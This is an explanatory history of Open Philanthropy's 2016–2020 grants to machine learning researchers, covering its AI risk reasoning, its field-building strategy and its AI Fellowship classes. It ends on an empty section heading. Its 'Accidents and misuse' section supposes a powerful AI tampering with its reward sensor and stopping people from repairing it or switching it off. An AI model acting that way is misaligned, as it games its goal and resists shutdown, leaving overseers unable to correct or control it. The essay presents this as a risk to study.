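# Why Open Philanthropy funded mainstream machine learning researchers on reliability problems, 2016–2020

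## What was Open Philanthropy, and what did it fear from advanced AI?

Open Philanthropy was a funder that gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Between 2016 and 2020 it paid professors and doctoral students in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most modern artificial intelligence (AI), to work on making AI systems reliable. Much of this research dealt with faults in existing systems, such as image classifiers that misread slightly altered pictures. But Open Philanthropy's staff worried that a far more powerful AI system might one day cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, and they hoped the grants would draw respected researchers and their students to work on that problem.

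### The funder and its way of choosing

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded to help people with modest sums decide where to give. Karnofsky recalled at a December 2017 event that Tuna and Moskovitz had more to give, possibly billions of dollars within their lifetimes, and little guidance on how to give it (transcript in GiveWell, 2018). According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, after helping the two donors give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

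Karnofsky led the organisation's thinking on AI, and he and Tuna gave final approval to grants. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, looked for grants in that field, investigated them and argued for them internally. He had earlier worked at two organisations concerned with large-scale risks, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had helped the latter run a 2015 competition for AI safety research grants. He had apparently left the post by May 2021, since Open Philanthropy later supported him as its former program officer (Open Philanthropy, 2022).

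Open Philanthropy compared possible fields of work, which it called causes, on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others are doing about it, and tractability is how much progress extra philanthropic money could bring about.

Within a cause, the staff were open to grants with a high risk of failure. In Open Philanthropy's essay *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared good philanthropy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The essay gives an example of two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value (the probability multiplied by the result) is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented. A funder who cares only about expected value should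 be indifferent between them.

Karnofsky then argued that risky philanthropy would often do more good than safer giving. Philanthropists don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, and they can wait decades for results. He also cited historical examples, especially the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He admitted in a footnote that survivorship bias might make such examples look more representative than they are, since people remember successes better than failures.

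This philosophy makes any one grant hard to judge by its outcome. If a funder expects most projects to fail, an outsider learns almost nothing from a failure and has to judge the portfolio and the reasoning behind it instead. The same essay also advises hesitation over projects that would suit another funder. Established computer science professors usually have other funders, so Open Philanthropy needed a further reason to support them. Karnofsky's reason was that leading researchers influence what their field takes seriously.

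### Transformative AI and the estimate of 2016

Open Philanthropy's term for the technology it had in mind was transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change in human life at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. He added a more detailed version, which a system could satisfy in any of several ways:

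- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the driver, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry.

A system can meet this standard while lacking many human abilities. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, which is a higher standard.

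Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more. A year later, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, restated the claim as a chance of over 10% by 2036, using a fixed year so that the deadline would not move when people repeated the claim later.

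Karnofsky's estimate relied little on surveys of experts. In the survey he found most useful, published by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, the median answer implied a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2024, and the mean answer implied the same chance by 2034. But he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisors, the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers listed kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not, and discussed how research might close each gap. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' own guesses implied a probability of 10% or more.

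This approach had obvious weaknesses, most of which Karnofsky stated himself. The three advisors were close friends of his and early in their careers, and he did not claim that they represented the field. The conversations were undocumented, so an outsider could not check them, and he conceded that it was unrealistic to aim to convince such a reader. He tried the conclusions on other researchers and saw few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable, though this does not show that they agreed.

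The estimate dates from 2016 and is not a current forecast, but it explains why the foundation acted when it did. Karnofsky wrote that even without it, AI would probably still have been a focus area, though a less urgent one.

It did matter a good deal to tractability, which had long been his main reservation. Karnofsky explained in a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that he used to expect AI methods to change so much before transformative AI arrived that current safety research would be irrelevant to it. That argument is weaker if transformative AI may be only 20 years away. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that some work was worth doing whenever transformative AI arrived. Even if the research proved useless, he thought, the money might still increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks.

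### Accidents and misuse

Karnofsky divided the dangers into two main kinds. Misuse risk is the danger that authoritarian rulers, terrorists or others seeking power use AI, or a technology whose development AI has sped up, for their own ends. Accident risk is the danger that a powerful AI system does great harm that nobody intended. He gave less priority to job losses and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and to attract more attention from others. Grants to machine learning researchers addressed accident risk, and this kind of research is called technical AI safety.

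His account of how an accident could happen starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward from its surroundings, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The AI company DeepMind had built such a system to play Atari video games. Its reward was the game score, and maximising the score produced very good play. A much more capable system acting in the world at large could instead make the sensor that reports its reward always show the maximum, and then keep anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would formally solve the problem its designers set, but it is plainly not what they wanted.

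In this example, the strategy benefits a system only once it is capable enough, and has enough access to the world, to carry it out. A weaker version under test would play the game well, and the designers would learn little from its good behaviour about how later versions would act.

One source of accidents is a mismatch between the goal people intend and the goal they write down. Karnofsky named another, which matters more for the grants on reliability. A system may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed and keep acting in a way that suited the old ones. Competition could make either problem worse if institutions raced to deploy systems and took too few precautions.

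Open Philanthropy's earlier and more tentative survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the same title as Karnofsky's essay), clarified that the fear was of a very intelligent machine pursuing a flawed goal exactly as its makers had written it, not of one misunderstanding them. The survey added that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals.

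Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, partly because he expected people to take measures against it. He thought the idea of such an accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, and he allowed that prevention might turn out to be relatively easy, in which case early work would look like a waste. The experts Dewey spoke to disagreed with one another. Some expected the difficulties to be resolved in the normal course of making AI useful, while others saw many unsolved problems that nobody knew how to approach. The case for spending money therefore rested on the expected-value reasoning used in hits-based giving, with a modest probability multiplied by enormous stakes.

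### How a model learns, and how it fails

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Nobody writes out the rules by which it recognises, say, a cat. Instead, a training program shows the model labelled photographs, compares its answers with the labels, computes a measure of error called the loss, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this many times over. In symbols, given *n* examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and correct answers *y*ᵢ, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

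(1/*n*) Σ L(f(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

Deep learning is the version of this that uses neural networks with many layers.

The sum includes only the training examples. Developers also check the finished model on examples they held back, but those normally come from the same source as the training examples. A good result therefore shows that the model does well on average on inputs like the ones it has seen.

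On ImageNet, a standard contest in labelling photographs, the best entry's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human, according to Karnofsky's figures. An error here means that the right label was not among the top five guesses. But in his 2017 talk, Dewey showed a picture of a panda that someone had crafted to make a neural network misclassify it. An input that someone has slightly changed on purpose to make a model get it wrong is called an *adversarial example*.

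*Robustness* is correct behaviour when an adversary has altered the inputs, or when the inputs differ from the training data. The latter kind of difference is called *distribution shift*, and it occurs, for example, when a driving system trained on dry roads first drives in snow. *Reliability* is the broader quality of behaving acceptably in situations unlike those of training. It includes robustness, calibrated uncertainty, where a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and verification, where researchers prove that a system has some property.

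*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their operators intend. One approach is *reward learning*, in which a system learns its goal from human behaviour, feedback or instruction instead of from a fixed formula. Dewey explained that this is needed because most things people care about, unlike the money in a bank account, are hard to measure and so hard to set as a goal. He named reward learning and reliability as the foundation's two priority areas for technical research.

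A system can be robust without having learned the right goal. For example, it might tamper with its own reward sensor, and do so competently in any environment. A system that has learned the right goal is still dangerous if it pursues that goal only in familiar environments.

### The limits of the published record

Nearly everything outsiders know about Open Philanthropy's reasons comes from its own essays, talks, grant pages and reviews of its work. It published far more than most funders do, but by design, the people who decided on a grant usually didn't write the public explanation. Staff argued for grants in internal papers, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, colleagues "translated" those papers for the public, as Open Philanthropy put it. This was meant to keep staff from avoiding good grants that would be hard to explain.

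Open Philanthropy's page on its $100,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute names Dewey as the investigator and includes a notice that he reviewed the page but did not write it, and that the institute's staff also reviewed it before publication. When Open Philanthropy later gave Dewey $175,000, he reviewed the page for that grant too. Letting grantees review these pages helps catch errors, but it may also discourage Open Philanthropy from publishing doubts about them.

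Open Philanthropy also disclosed less about its grants just as its AI programme was growing. Until September 2016 it wrote in depth about most of them; after that, it announced, detailed write-ups were no longer the default. Its reasons included the work the write-ups took and the risk that publicity could damage work in controversial areas. From August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, which matters because the AI programme relied so much on a circle of friends.

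*Our Grantmaking So Far*, a March 2017 update by Helen Toner, described the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without meeting either condition, after a shortened check for risks to the organisation. Karnofsky said at the December 2017 event that he would sometimes read a proposal, feel unpersuaded, and approve it because the program officer knew the area better.

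The rule does not show that the approvers doubted any particular grant to a machine learning researcher. They may well have doubted fewer of these grants than others, since senior staff spent more of their own time on AI in 2016 than on any other cause. But a sincere published reason could still leave out what persuaded the program officer or what left an approver unconvinced. Karnofsky's essays and Dewey's talk, which they gave in their own names, are better evidence of why the programme existed than a grant page is of why one professor received the money.

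## Why did it want established machine learning researchers to work on the problem?

A foundation that feared AI accidents could simply have paid the people who were already trying to prevent them. In his May 2016 essay on the philanthropic opportunity in AI, Karnofsky planned to support some of those people, but he also wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles. He did not number his reasons, but they amount to an argument with four premises:

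1. The groups then working on AI risk overlapped little with mainstream machine learning.
2. AI and machine learning researchers were the people best able to judge which technical problems were tractable.
3. Their field gave them little incentive, culturally or institutionally, to engage with the risks.
4. Anyone who promoted a line of safety research without the input and support of leading researchers could make people take the whole subject less seriously.

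If all this is right, Open Philanthropy had to build relationships with leading researchers and get respected ones to participate early on. So Karnofsky planned to seek a lot of advice before committing to major grants.

### How solid were the premises?

The groups working on AI risk were few and small. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of two of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Most such groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky was giving his impression, rather than a count, when he claimed that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. But he knew these groups well, and the foundation had hired Dewey in 2015 to survey the field.

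The foundation had already relied on experts' technical judgement in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, where an expert panel chose the winners. Karnofsky wrote that the foundation would not have joined if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose them. Dewey added in 2017 that machine learning already had people with the skills that alignment research needs. But he did not know where to find people to study how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI, since that subject had no natural academic home.

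But this is a reason to consult competent researchers, not necessarily famous ones. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were early in their careers but could already advise the foundation on technical problems. The main reason to involve *leading* researchers is the claim that safety research could backfire without their support.

Karnofsky gave little evidence for that claim. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed somewhat to inaccurate media coverage. Such coverage might lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any talk of risk. This is plausible, but it concerns the effects of publicity, and he gave no example of a research programme that had damaged the subject because leading researchers had not backed it.

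The evidence on incentives was mixed. In his companion essay on transformative AI, Karnofsky described his advisors' work listing AI's open problems as time-consuming, highly speculative and unlikely to lead directly to career advancement. A researcher who wants a permanent post has good reason to avoid such work. But some private laboratories had expressed informal interest in the risks, and many strong academics had applied to the 2015 competition. Their applications could mean that the field was less reluctant than he thought, or that money was enough to overcome its reluctance. The foundation's plan makes most sense if the second explanation is right.

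### Relationships and legitimacy

Open Philanthropy hoped to build relationships with established researchers and to give AI safety more legitimacy. Through the relationships, it could learn, for example, which problems looked solvable and whose work was good, and perhaps influence what the researchers did next. Legitimacy mostly helps other researchers. When a respected professor works on AI safety, colleagues and students can do so with less risk of looking foolish.

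Technical discussion with researchers and a better reputation for safety research are separate benefits, and either can come without the other. Karnofsky's three advisors discussed technical questions with him at length and in detail, but they were junior researchers who could hardly make the subject respectable. A famous professor who publicly praised safety research would help its reputation even if he had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

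Open Philanthropy's relationships with researchers gave it both influence and information in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that a major reason for considering its contribution of $1,186,000 was the hope that, as a potential funder, it could take a larger part in the process than the institute would otherwise have allowed. Amodei, a researcher it trusted, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Staff thought that these proposals would probably not have advanced without him. The foundation also learned through its technical advisors that some applicants were worried about who sat on the panel, and it passed this on to the institute.

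The same update lists, as a separate benefit, an increase in the "perceived legitimacy and necessity" of AI safety research. The staff were much less sure of their own contribution to this. They did not know how large the increase had been, and they thought their money had probably added relatively little to it because the competition would have gone ahead without them.

Open Philanthropy's best example of what a respected participant can do was Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley. When the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, was preparing a call for proposals, Russell argued for including language similar to that of the 2015 competition. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation official had contacted him partly because of an open letter on AI research priorities that the Future of Life Institute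 had published. A government agency's invitation for proposals on a subject shows researchers across the country that the subject is a normal one to work on. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have somewhat more influence over such agencies than it had expected.

Legitimacy was also part of the case for a 2016 grant to help Russell launch a research centre. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) says the centre could help make AI safety a recognised field of research and make the topic easier for researchers to study and take up. These benefits would go mostly to people outside the centre.

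The two benefits also need different evidence. If the relationships are useful, the foundation should be choosing better projects, and its staff can at least try to judge whether it is. If legitimacy is growing, researchers whom the foundation has never paid should start working on safety, but it is much harder to trace their decisions to a grant.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had once treated the silence of established researchers as evidence against the risk. He described his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account that he published in summary form in September 2016. He first encountered the problem in 2007, when people introduced him to MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas. The topic fascinated him, and he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's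 ideas, and nobody with impressive and relevant expertise seemed to endorse them. He considered this lack of endorsement the most important fact about MIRI, and assumed that the real experts had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state.

By 2012 he thought he had identified the most likely counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an *agent*, which acts by itself to reach a goal, but such AI might instead be a *tool*, which gives people information and leaves them to act. He made this distinction part of a long public criticism of MIRI.

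His confidence faded after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that his friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In June 2014, while Open Philanthropy was making a first, shallow investigation, he guessed that the field was inactive because people had neglected it, not because they had good reason to be confident that all was well.

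The biggest change came after the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and would have predicted that researchers would ignore or pan it. But it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that aligning the values of AI systems was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's safety conference in Puerto Rico then persuaded him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He did not count the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was too broad.

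Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning also affected his views. It suggested that agents might be easier to build than useful tools, and that it would be very hard to see how a system reached its answers.

By early 2015, Karnofsky believed that no academic field specialised in the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions, and did not belong to any branch of computer science or correspond to any recognisable near-term problem. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his changes of view had turned him from a sceptic of supporting work on AI risk into an advocate, and that this was a major reason the foundation took up such work.

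In 2012 Karnofsky had inferred from silence that strong counterarguments existed, but a few years later he inferred from weak criticism that they did not. The later inference is better, because a widely discussed book gives critics a reason to speak up. Some may still have thought the idea too silly to answer, though, and Karnofsky was judging the criticisms himself and relied mainly on friends to learn what the field thought. He acknowledged that readers who held his earlier outlook might not be persuaded by his reasons, and that he would not necessarily consider those readers unreasonable.

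This history supports the legitimacy argument better than anything in the May essay does. A professional evaluator of charities had discounted an idea for years, largely because the right people did not endorse it, and other outsiders presumably did the same. People also received MIRI and Bostrom differently, which suggests that the source of an argument affects how people respond to it. But Karnofsky thought Bostrom had stated the case more clearly and carefully, so reputation can't explain the whole difference.

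Karnofsky also wrote that successful machine learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to reflect on long-term risks, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about those risks than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. So he needed established researchers for their judgement of technical problems and their standing with colleagues, rather than to tell him whether the danger was real.

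### The conversations of early 2016

Before publishing the May essay, the foundation's staff approached AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, to describe their plans and ask for criticism. They especially sought out sceptics. Karnofsky reported that they requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of the 25 were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at top departments and laboratories.

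The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. They spoke to a couple of highly sceptical researchers, and a few high-profile people they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke to had not spent significant time on the risks. To the extent that these researchers had views, they seemed generally supportive, though Karnofsky warned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written.

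If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics made up 8% of the people interviewed. If the ten people who were not interviewed were all strong sceptics too, the share would be 12 out of 35, or about a third. That is an extreme assumption, since some of them may just have been busy or not yet have replied. Neither figure describes the field as a whole, because the staff did not choose people at random. They looked for critics, which would tend to raise the share of sceptics, and they used their own networks, which could have lowered it.

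The answers are also hard to assess, because the conversations were confidential and often short, and outsiders have only Karnofsky's summary. The researchers presumably knew that they were talking to a foundation with money to give, and few people would want to offend a possible funder. Polite interest from someone who has barely considered a question is weak evidence about the answer, and by Karnofsky's own reasoning it should count for about as little as the silence that had once misled him.

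The conversations are better evidence on the more practical question of whether approaching mainstream researchers would provoke hostility, which it mostly did not. They also fit the claim that the field gave its members little reason to think about the risks. Karnofsky said only that his view of the foundation's plans had become slightly more positive.

### Was the foundation listening to an echo chamber?

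The foundation's confidence in the cause came largely from a small group of people who knew and agreed with one another. In the May essay, Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views too strongly. According to Open Philanthropy's longer account of how he changed his mind, he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had affected his views, but only in a relatively minor way.

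His general reply was in the essay on hits-based giving, where Open Philanthropy declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding intellectual bubbles. If a few projects account for most of a funder's impact, rejecting the ideas of the people who best share its values could cost it one of them. Karnofsky wrote that if he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. The foundation instead adopted five precautions:

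- Staff disclose relevant connections to the people who decide on a grant.
- They look for opposing views and the best counterarguments before a decision.
- Key staff try to understand the most important issues for themselves, as far as is practical.
- They ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement.
- They consult colleagues who have no such relationships.

The 25 conversations were a serious attempt to find opposing views. Still, the reply gives a reason why a funder might accept the risk of an echo chamber, but it isn't evidence that this funder had avoided one. Karnofsky expected that even an ideal grant would often look to outsiders like speculation from a self-reinforcing bubble. If so, outsiders can't use that appearance to tell a good grant from a bad one. He did think it would be a bad sign if no experts at all agreed with the foundation, but Russell's support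 alone was enough to meet that minimum standard.

This objection weakens the foundation's estimates of risk and timing more than its case for involving mainstream researchers. A funder that distrusts its own circle has more reason to bring in outsiders. Grants to professors could partly correct the problem if the professors feel free to tell the foundation it is wrong.

### Accepting money and being persuaded

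A professor may also take a grant simply because laboratories always need money. The professor doesn't have to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, or keep working on safety after the grant ends.

Part of the answer is in Dewey's 2017 talk. He said the foundation took a personal, hands-on approach to academic grants because the problems it cared about were a little unusual and hard to communicate. It started some professors with planning grants, so that both sides had time to discuss where their interests overlapped. It also held a workshop where grantees and potential grantees gave talks on alignment. Dewey thought the participants had taken to the problems quickly. Their ideas stayed close to their earlier fields, but their approach was closer to what he thought alignment might require. Finding common ground with researchers had been easier than expected.

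His report is encouraging, though he was assessing his own programme. Researchers could have found common ground with him quickly either because his arguments had convinced them or because they were good at describing their existing interests in a funder's terms. Open Philanthropy's staff knew the second was possible, and wrote in their review of the 2015 competition that they had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

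How much a researcher's doubts about the foundation's concerns matter depends on which benefit the foundation wanted. It can learn from a professor who thinks its fears are exaggerated, and a candid sceptic may be more useful to it than a believer who is too polite to criticise it. A professor with some private doubts can also give the field legitimacy, because students can cite and build on a respected professor's good safety papers without knowing what the professor believes about catastrophe. This effect weakens if colleagues conclude that the professor is doing the work only for the money.

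The foundation's larger hope was that people would think seriously about how to prevent a catastrophe, which required persuading some of them to do so. Dewey expected many of the good ideas to come from doctoral students, who would start thinking about these problems earlier in their careers.

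## How was a grant to a professor supposed to build a field?

A grant to a professor pays for a few people in one laboratory, but Open Philanthropy hoped such grants would eventually produce many more researchers than it could fund directly. Dewey called this strategy *field building*, which means increasing the number and quality of people who work on a subject, and the connections between them.

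### A profession that exists in advance

In his 2017 talk, Dewey compared two scenarios. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise, perhaps quite early, when few people have spent much of their careers thinking full time about its long-term consequences. In the other, it comes after a profession of such people has existed for a while, including some of the best machine learning researchers and the best people in policy, and they have had time to criticise one another's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were a lot more likely in the second scenario.

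This is plausible, but Dewey's two futures differ in timing as well as preparation. If transformative AI comes early, everyone has less time to solve the technical problems, and a grant to a professor doesn't change that. So the gap between the two futures is larger than the benefit field building could bring.

Field building also suited a funder that did not know which measures would help, because trained researchers can change direction when the problem becomes clearer. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account of the foundation's work, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that in the early years there weren't many obvious ways to improve the outcome. The foundation therefore supported academic research, new institutions and the training of experts, and it funded many people who disagreed with one another about the risks.

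Dewey acknowledged that a funder trying to affect the long-term course of civilisation can't run the experiment several times to see which grants worked. He proposed tracking how the fields grew instead, so that the foundation could at least tell which of its activities made them grow. He said growth could be measured, but that it wasn't certain to be the right aim.

Tracking the field's growth would not show whether a larger field makes a catastrophe less likely. Growth is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide who belongs to the field, and the count can rise without any new research if professors describe old work in new terms. And a field can grow for reasons unrelated to its funders, such as a general boom in machine learning.

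At the December 2017 event, an audience member asked Karnofsky whether a company like Google could do so much work on making AI more capable that it would drown out the foundation's efforts. According to GiveWell's transcript, he called the worry valid and agreed that people in AI increasingly wanted to work in industry. But he thought that even a medium-sized academic field would make a big difference if Google eventually needed its advice. He also thought good academic work on safety would make it easier to persuade companies to hire their own safety teams. Both answers depend on companies being willing to listen, which a grant to a university could not ensure.

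### Professors, students and workshops

Dewey said a research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where people can discuss which questions matter most. He called funding these a puzzle of "chickens and eggs", because each depends on the others.

A student who wants to write a thesis on alignment needs a supervisor who will accept the topic. A professor has little reason to offer it if no good students ask for it and there is nowhere to present the results. A workshop needs speakers and an audience, and Dewey pointed out that professors and students do most of the organising. The field never starts if everyone waits for the others, but a funder can get it started by supporting students, professors and workshops at once, before any of them would be worth supporting alone.

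The foundation started mostly with professors. An academic grant typically pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, so one grant can bring in a whole group. The professor can also recruit new students when the first ones leave. But the students depend on the professor's interests, so if the professor loses interest in safety, the whole group may stop working on it.

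Workshops could reach people the foundation had not funded. Machine learning researchers publish and exchange results mainly at conferences rather than in journals, so Dewey favoured workshops held within the major conferences, citing Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild as an example. Researchers already at a conference can attend a workshop there without joining a new community or applying to a foundation.

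But professors and students have to understand the problems before they can organise a workshop, which helps explain why Dewey spent so much time talking to individual researchers. If he could convince a few, they could explain the problems to colleagues in the language of their own field.

### Would the students finish in time?

Dewey thought it obvious that field building could pay off over many decades. He also claimed, more surprisingly, that funding doctoral students was among the best ways to prepare if transformative AI came soon. Many of them already had the necessary skills, he argued, so the foundation should get them thinking about alignment as early as possible.

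A doctorate takes about five years, though, judging by the fellowship the foundation later set up, which paid students until the end of their fifth year. A student who began in autumn 2017 would finish in 2022 and have 14 years to work before 2036, the year in Dewey's forecast. If the student became a professor immediately, which is very optimistic, a second generation could finish in 2027 and a third in 2032.

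Dewey's claim is reasonable if "soon" means within about 20 years, the period for which he wanted the foundation's work to be useful, but much weaker if it means within five. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10%, spread evenly over the 19 years from 2017, about 2.6 percentage points would fall in the five years before the 2017 student graduates. That is roughly a quarter of the total, and the share would be smaller if later years were more likely than earlier ones.

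The delay was shorter than the length of a doctorate suggests, because students do research before they graduate and the foundation could recruit people who were already partway through one. Aditi Raghunathan, one of the first fellows, was in her second year at Stanford when she was chosen.

Dewey claimed that students were among the *best* options for short timelines, but his argument shows only that they were a fairly quick one. A researcher who already has a doctorate could start just as early, with more experience. Students may be easier to interest in a new subject and cheaper to pay, but Dewey did not compare the two groups in his talk.

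### The fellowship for doctoral students

Until 2017, the foundation had supported students mainly through their professors. Dewey was enthusiastic about offering students fellowships directly, a common way to fund doctoral students in machine learning, but he expected the first attempts to be experimental. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) that it aimed to support a small group of promising researchers and create a community with a culture of trust and debate. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

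The foundation gave fellows what it called a broad mandate to think through which kinds of research would be most valuable, share ideas with other students and professors, and act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve the outcome of progress in AI. *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students in UCSB GradPost, carried a later call for applications, open to full-time doctoral students in any country and on any research topic within AI. Each fellow would receive a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research every year, plus tuition and fees.

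The foundation announced three classes in the years to 2020:

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years | Average per fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | about $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | about $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |

The total is 25 fellows and about $5.87 million. The costs are estimates because tuition and exchange rates could change. For the 2018 class, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gives a total of $1,135,000, which is $110,000 lower. The averages also depend on how far along the fellows were, since a third-year student needs fewer years of support than a new one.

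Fewer than 5% of applicants succeeded each year, so there was no shortage of students who wanted the money. The jump in applications in 2020 may mean that more students had become interested in the long-term effects of AI, or simply that more had heard of a generous fellowship. Anyone tracking the growth of the field, as Dewey proposed, would have to distinguish between the two.

The research interests of the 2018 fellows varied widely:

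- Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable and fair, especially when an adversary is present.
- Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings, with theoretical guarantees.
- Ruth Fong studied the internal representations of neural networks, in order to explain and improve them.
- Jon Gauthier built computational models of how people acquire and understand language.
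- Michael Janner wanted to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines.
- Chris Maddison worked on mathematical tools for fitting large and expressive models.
- Noam Brown applied game theory to situations with hidden information, and had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker.

Only Raghunathan's and Berkenkamp's descriptions mention reliability or safety. Open Philanthropy chose people first, judging them on their academic strength, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and on whether they wanted to put AI's large, long-term effects at the centre of their research. If it had started with a list of safety problems and looked for people to solve them, it would hardly have chosen this group.

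That last criterion gave safety some weight in the selection, but it concerns what applicants intended to do, which is harder to check than what they had done. Students could propose any topic, so they did not have to present ordinary research as safety research. They still had a reason to exaggerate their interest in the long term.

Later classes included more fellows whose work was close to the foundation's concerns. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) describes three of the eight fellows as working on robust or reliable systems, and another, Smitha Milli, as trying to make systems more "value-aligned". But Aidan Gomez, in the same class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which could make AI more capable sooner. Dewey had said in his talk that much safety research requires a certain level of capability, and that he was unsure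 whether to see safety and capability as competitors in a race. Someone who sees them that way would consider part of this money harmful unless the fellows later changed direction.

By 2020, there were early signs of the cycle that Dewey had in mind, as researchers who had been junior when Open Philanthropy met them were training students it wanted to support. The foundation's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) lists Dami Choi, a student in Toronto whose supervisors included Maddison, a fellow from the first class. It also lists Dan Hendrycks and Frances Ding, who had Steinhardt as an adviser at Berkeley. Four years earlier, Steinhardt had been one of the early-career researchers who helped Karnofsky think about transformative AI.

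These examples show that the cycle can work quickly, but they don't show that the fellowship caused it. Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he became a fellow, and had helped found AlphaGo, its project to build a program that plays the board game Go. He might well have become a supervisor without the foundation's money.

Separately from the fellowship, Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 in 2018 for two early-career researchers' studies. It described this as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting people who were qualified and "value-aligned", meaning here that they shared the foundation's aims. That term does not appear in the fellowship pages' descriptions of the fellows.

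### Lessons from earlier fields

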